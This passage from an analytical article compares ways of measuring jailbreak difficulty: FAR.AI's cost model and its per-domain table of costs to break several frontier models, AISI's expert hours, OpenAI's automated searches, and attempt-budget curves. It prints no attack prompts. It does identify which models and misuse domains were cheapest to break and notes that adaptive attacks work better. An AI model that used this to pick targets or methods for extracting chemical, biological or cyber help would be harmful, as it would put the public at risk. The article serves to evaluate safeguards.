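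One measure of effort is the number of variants an attacker has to try before one passes both tests. Each variant gets a weight between 0 and 1, its estimated chance of passing. If the pool has V variants and their weights add up to W, the attacker has to try about V/W of them. With 1,000 variants and a total weight of 10, that is about 100.

*Near-duplicates.* Ten jailbreaks may be ten different ideas or ten versions of one idea. FAR.AI compares every pair by dividing the number of building blocks that both contain by the number that either contains, leaving out any that all variants share. This gives an overlap ρ between 0 and 1. The effective number of distinct jailbreaks is then

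N = (Σ wᵢ)² / (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ ρᵢⱼ)

where wᵢ is the weight of variant i. For ten jailbreaks of equal weight with nothing in common, N is 10. If they are all identical in composition, N is 1. If every pair has an overlap of one third, N is 100 / (10 + 90/3), or 2.5.

FAR.AI divides the number the formula would give with no overlap, here 10, by N. The result is a redundancy factor of 4. The whole calculation is

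Cost = c × (8 + s × 95) × (V/W) × redundancy factor

If an attempt costs two cents, the numbers in these examples give $0.02 × 17.5 × 100 × 4 = $140.

The table shows FAR.AI's estimates for a careful attacker and for a "blind" one who gives every variant the longer test.

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, careful | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
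| Grok 4.5, blind | $719 | over $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, careful | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind | $3,300 | over $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5, either | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, either | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

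Screening cuts the cost by a factor of about 5 to 11. FAR.AI also varied the length of the screen from one attempt to 30. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini at every length, with a median cost over the five domains that ranged from $122 to $323, compared with $285 to $979 for Gemini.

The order of the models is therefore stable, but the order of the domains isn't. FAR.AI's launch announcement describes cyber as Grok's weakest domain, with an average cost of $24 per jailbreak. But in the modeled costs, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok had any universal jailbreaks. This may be because random search found many cyber jailbreaks that were near-duplicates or barely reliable enough, and the cost model discounts both.

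### What "over $14,200" means

When FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then replaces W with 3, following the rule of three, and reports the result as a 95% confidence lower bound.

The limit applies to the average cost, although FAR.AI describes it as the minimum an attacker would have to spend. If 0.3% of variants worked, an attacker would need 333 tries on average but would have a 26% chance of finding a working variant within the first 100. So some attackers would pay much less than $14,200 even if the limit is correct. The limit also applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool.

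The figure can't be used to compare the two strongest models either. It is the same for all four models, even though the formula includes each model's own price per attempt. It is also the same for the careful attacker and the blind one, even though the blind attacker makes many more attempts per variant. It therefore seems to be one shared limit, not a separate estimate for each model.

FAR.AI says the cost of breaking a model varied by more than a hundredfold. The modeled cost of breaking either of the two strongest models was at least 139 times that of breaking Grok in chemistry, and at least 69 times in cyber. The true gap could be much larger, because nobody knows how far the costs for the strongest models exceed the limit.

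### Problems with the dollar measure

Discounting similar jailbreaks as duplicates doesn't quite fit the attacker that FAR.AI describes. Someone who tries 1,000 variants in random order, ten of which work, will find the first after about 91 tries on average, whether or not the ten are alike. Similarity would matter to an attacker with a different collection of building blocks, who might lack the one idea that all ten depend on. It would also matter to the developer, who might be able to stop all ten with one repair. The effective number of distinct jailbreaks is useful in both of these cases, but multiplying by the redundancy factor overstates the random searcher's effort.

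Cost per jailbreak also rises with the developer's prices. If a company doubled what it charges per token and changed nothing else, its model would appear twice as hard to break. Gemini's average cost per jailbreak was 4.8 times Grok's, but random search needed only 3.5 times as many variants per success. The rest of the difference came from the higher cost of each variant. The share of variants that worked is probably the better figure for comparing defenses.

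In FAR.AI's calculations, raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak lowers the estimated effort of finding one. Fewer variants should meet a higher threshold, but the test to confirm one is also shorter, and this second effect is larger. The estimated effort therefore depends partly on how much proof the attacker wants.

FAR.AI acknowledges that its dollar figures are for an attacker who already has its toolkit, so they exclude the work of building the toolkit and the red-teamer's time. An attacker who had the expert's 500 variants would need to try only one or two against Grok, but writing those variants took experience.

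The judges checked whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct. (They also missed some successful answers, as described earlier.) FAR.AI argues that checking accuracy wouldn't change its conclusions, because Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks only slightly reduce the abilities of the strongest models. But that study tested only Claude models, mostly with ciphers. All the universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test of the newest models were against Grok and Gemini, so the quality of those answers has not been measured.

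The most important limit of FAR.AI's test is that it used only fixed attacks. None of them used the target's answers to improve the next prompt, and the follow-up messages were the same whatever the model said. FAR.AI left out adaptive searches such as GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking because they would cost too much to run across the whole test, though it expects them to do better against the most robust models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* supports this expectation. Most of the attacks that still worked on these two models were adaptive, and fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. FAR.AI's test is therefore most informative about the weaker models, where fixed attacks are enough.

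### Hours of expert work

An expert can change strategy after each of the model's answers, so timing how long an expert takes to find a working attack covers the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently produces harmful and accurate information, so a single toxic remark would not count.

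In its best-known comparison, AISI tested two models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on biological misuse. Finding a working attack on the first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much work. However, the comparison covers only two models, which AISI doesn't name, and biology is one of the most heavily defended domains.

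AISI found much less progress elsewhere. The same model could take far less time to break for other kinds of misuse than for biological misuse. Even for biological misuse, recent models from different companies differed greatly in how hard they were to break. Open-weight models were quick to break because anyone who runs them can remove the safety training and leave out the filters. AISI thinks these differences come mainly from how much work each company puts into its defenses. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

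More recently, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

AISI then tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, with OpenAI repairing the system after each. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round that OpenAI reports, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, apparently without reducing its abilities. OpenAI worked on fixes for the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

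FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for these same two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The results don't contradict each other, because AISI's experts could adapt, and OpenAI gave them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had responded to AISI's findings. A criminal would have none of the information OpenAI gave AISI and would presumably need longer to find an attack. Still, the comparison shows that a failure to find a universal jailbreak may be weak evidence that a model can withstand a skilled attacker.

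Anthropic has also used hours of work as evidence for its constitutional classifiers, which screen requests and answers according to written rules. The title of its 2025 paper on the first version mentions thousands of hours of red teaming. The unsuccessful search before Fable 5's launch took thousands of hours too.

If every hour had the same chance of success, we could infer from 3,000 hours without success, using the rule of three, that finding a working attack takes more than about 1,000 hours on average. But a person who has studied one system for 100 hours is much more likely to succeed in the next hour than a newcomer, so 3,000 hours split among 300 people is weaker evidence than the same total split among ten equally skilled people.

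AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that a fix for the jailbreak that led to the US restrictions was in place when Fable 5 returned on July 1. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, so its clean result applies to the service with that fix.

### Computing time

OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using several methods, including reinforcement learning. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia A100 chips, or about 80 years on a single chip.

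OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take an agent hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that fell to 0%.

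This is a demanding test of usefulness, because the attacker gets credit only for finished tasks. But the 0% is for one known attack, after a repair aimed partly at that attack. AISI's experts found jailbreaks for the same family of models within hours, so people may still quickly find another attack even after a very large automated search.

### Success by number of attempts

Some system cards report how a model's resistance changes as an attacker makes more attempts. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 did this for prompt injection. Its results for one and 200 attempts, described earlier, show how much persistence helps an attacker and how much of that advantage the extra safeguards remove.

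For GPT-5.6, OpenAI plots how what it calls the worst-case defender success rate changes with the attacker's budget. The attacks are multi-turn conversations developed from OpenAI's own red teaming, and the attacker can probe the model and adapt. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns that results vary more at large budgets, because both the model and the grader must then be robust in every scenario.

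This test covers the model without the filters and monitors that protect the public product, so its results can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's or AISI's. In OpenAI's newer prompt-injection tests, an automated attacker called GPT-Red tries to break the model, and OpenAI reports the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries. That is an average per attempt, so it doesn't measure persistence, which the same system card does measure for jailbreaks.

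OpenAI's later announcement, *Path to Astra*, also gives a rate without a budget. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like any average per attempt, the refusal rate doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by trying again.

### Why the units don't convert

All of these measures rate a defense by how long an attacker has to search for a working attack. If the search fails, testers can report only how much effort wasn't enough, whichever measure they use. But the measures differ in what they count as effort and in what kind of success ends the search.

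| Measure | What ends the search | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's dollars | A fixed variant that works on at least 75% of requests in a domain | Building the toolkit, expert labor, adaptive attacks |
| AISI's expert hours | A universal jailbreak, by any method | Computing costs, years of training, the value of privileged access |
| OpenAI's computing hours | The end of the planned search | Engineers' time, ideas the search can't produce |
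| Attempts in system cards | One success in a scenario | The work of designing the attack, the risk of a ban |

Converting hours to dollars requires assuming a particular attacker. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 would cost $600. That is far below FAR.AI's limit of $14,200 for similar models, but FAR.AI's attacker can't adapt and AISI's had help from OpenAI. The $600 also pays for rare skills, and a novice can't make up for lacking them by working longer at a lower wage.

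The number of attempts is just as hard to convert into time or money. A script can send 200 prompts in minutes for a few dollars, while a person who studies each answer might need days. On a service that bans accounts, the same 200 attempts could cost much more than their token price. An attacker who buys or copies a finished jailbreak does none of the original search, so the testers' measurement doesn't reflect that attacker's effort, whichever unit they used.
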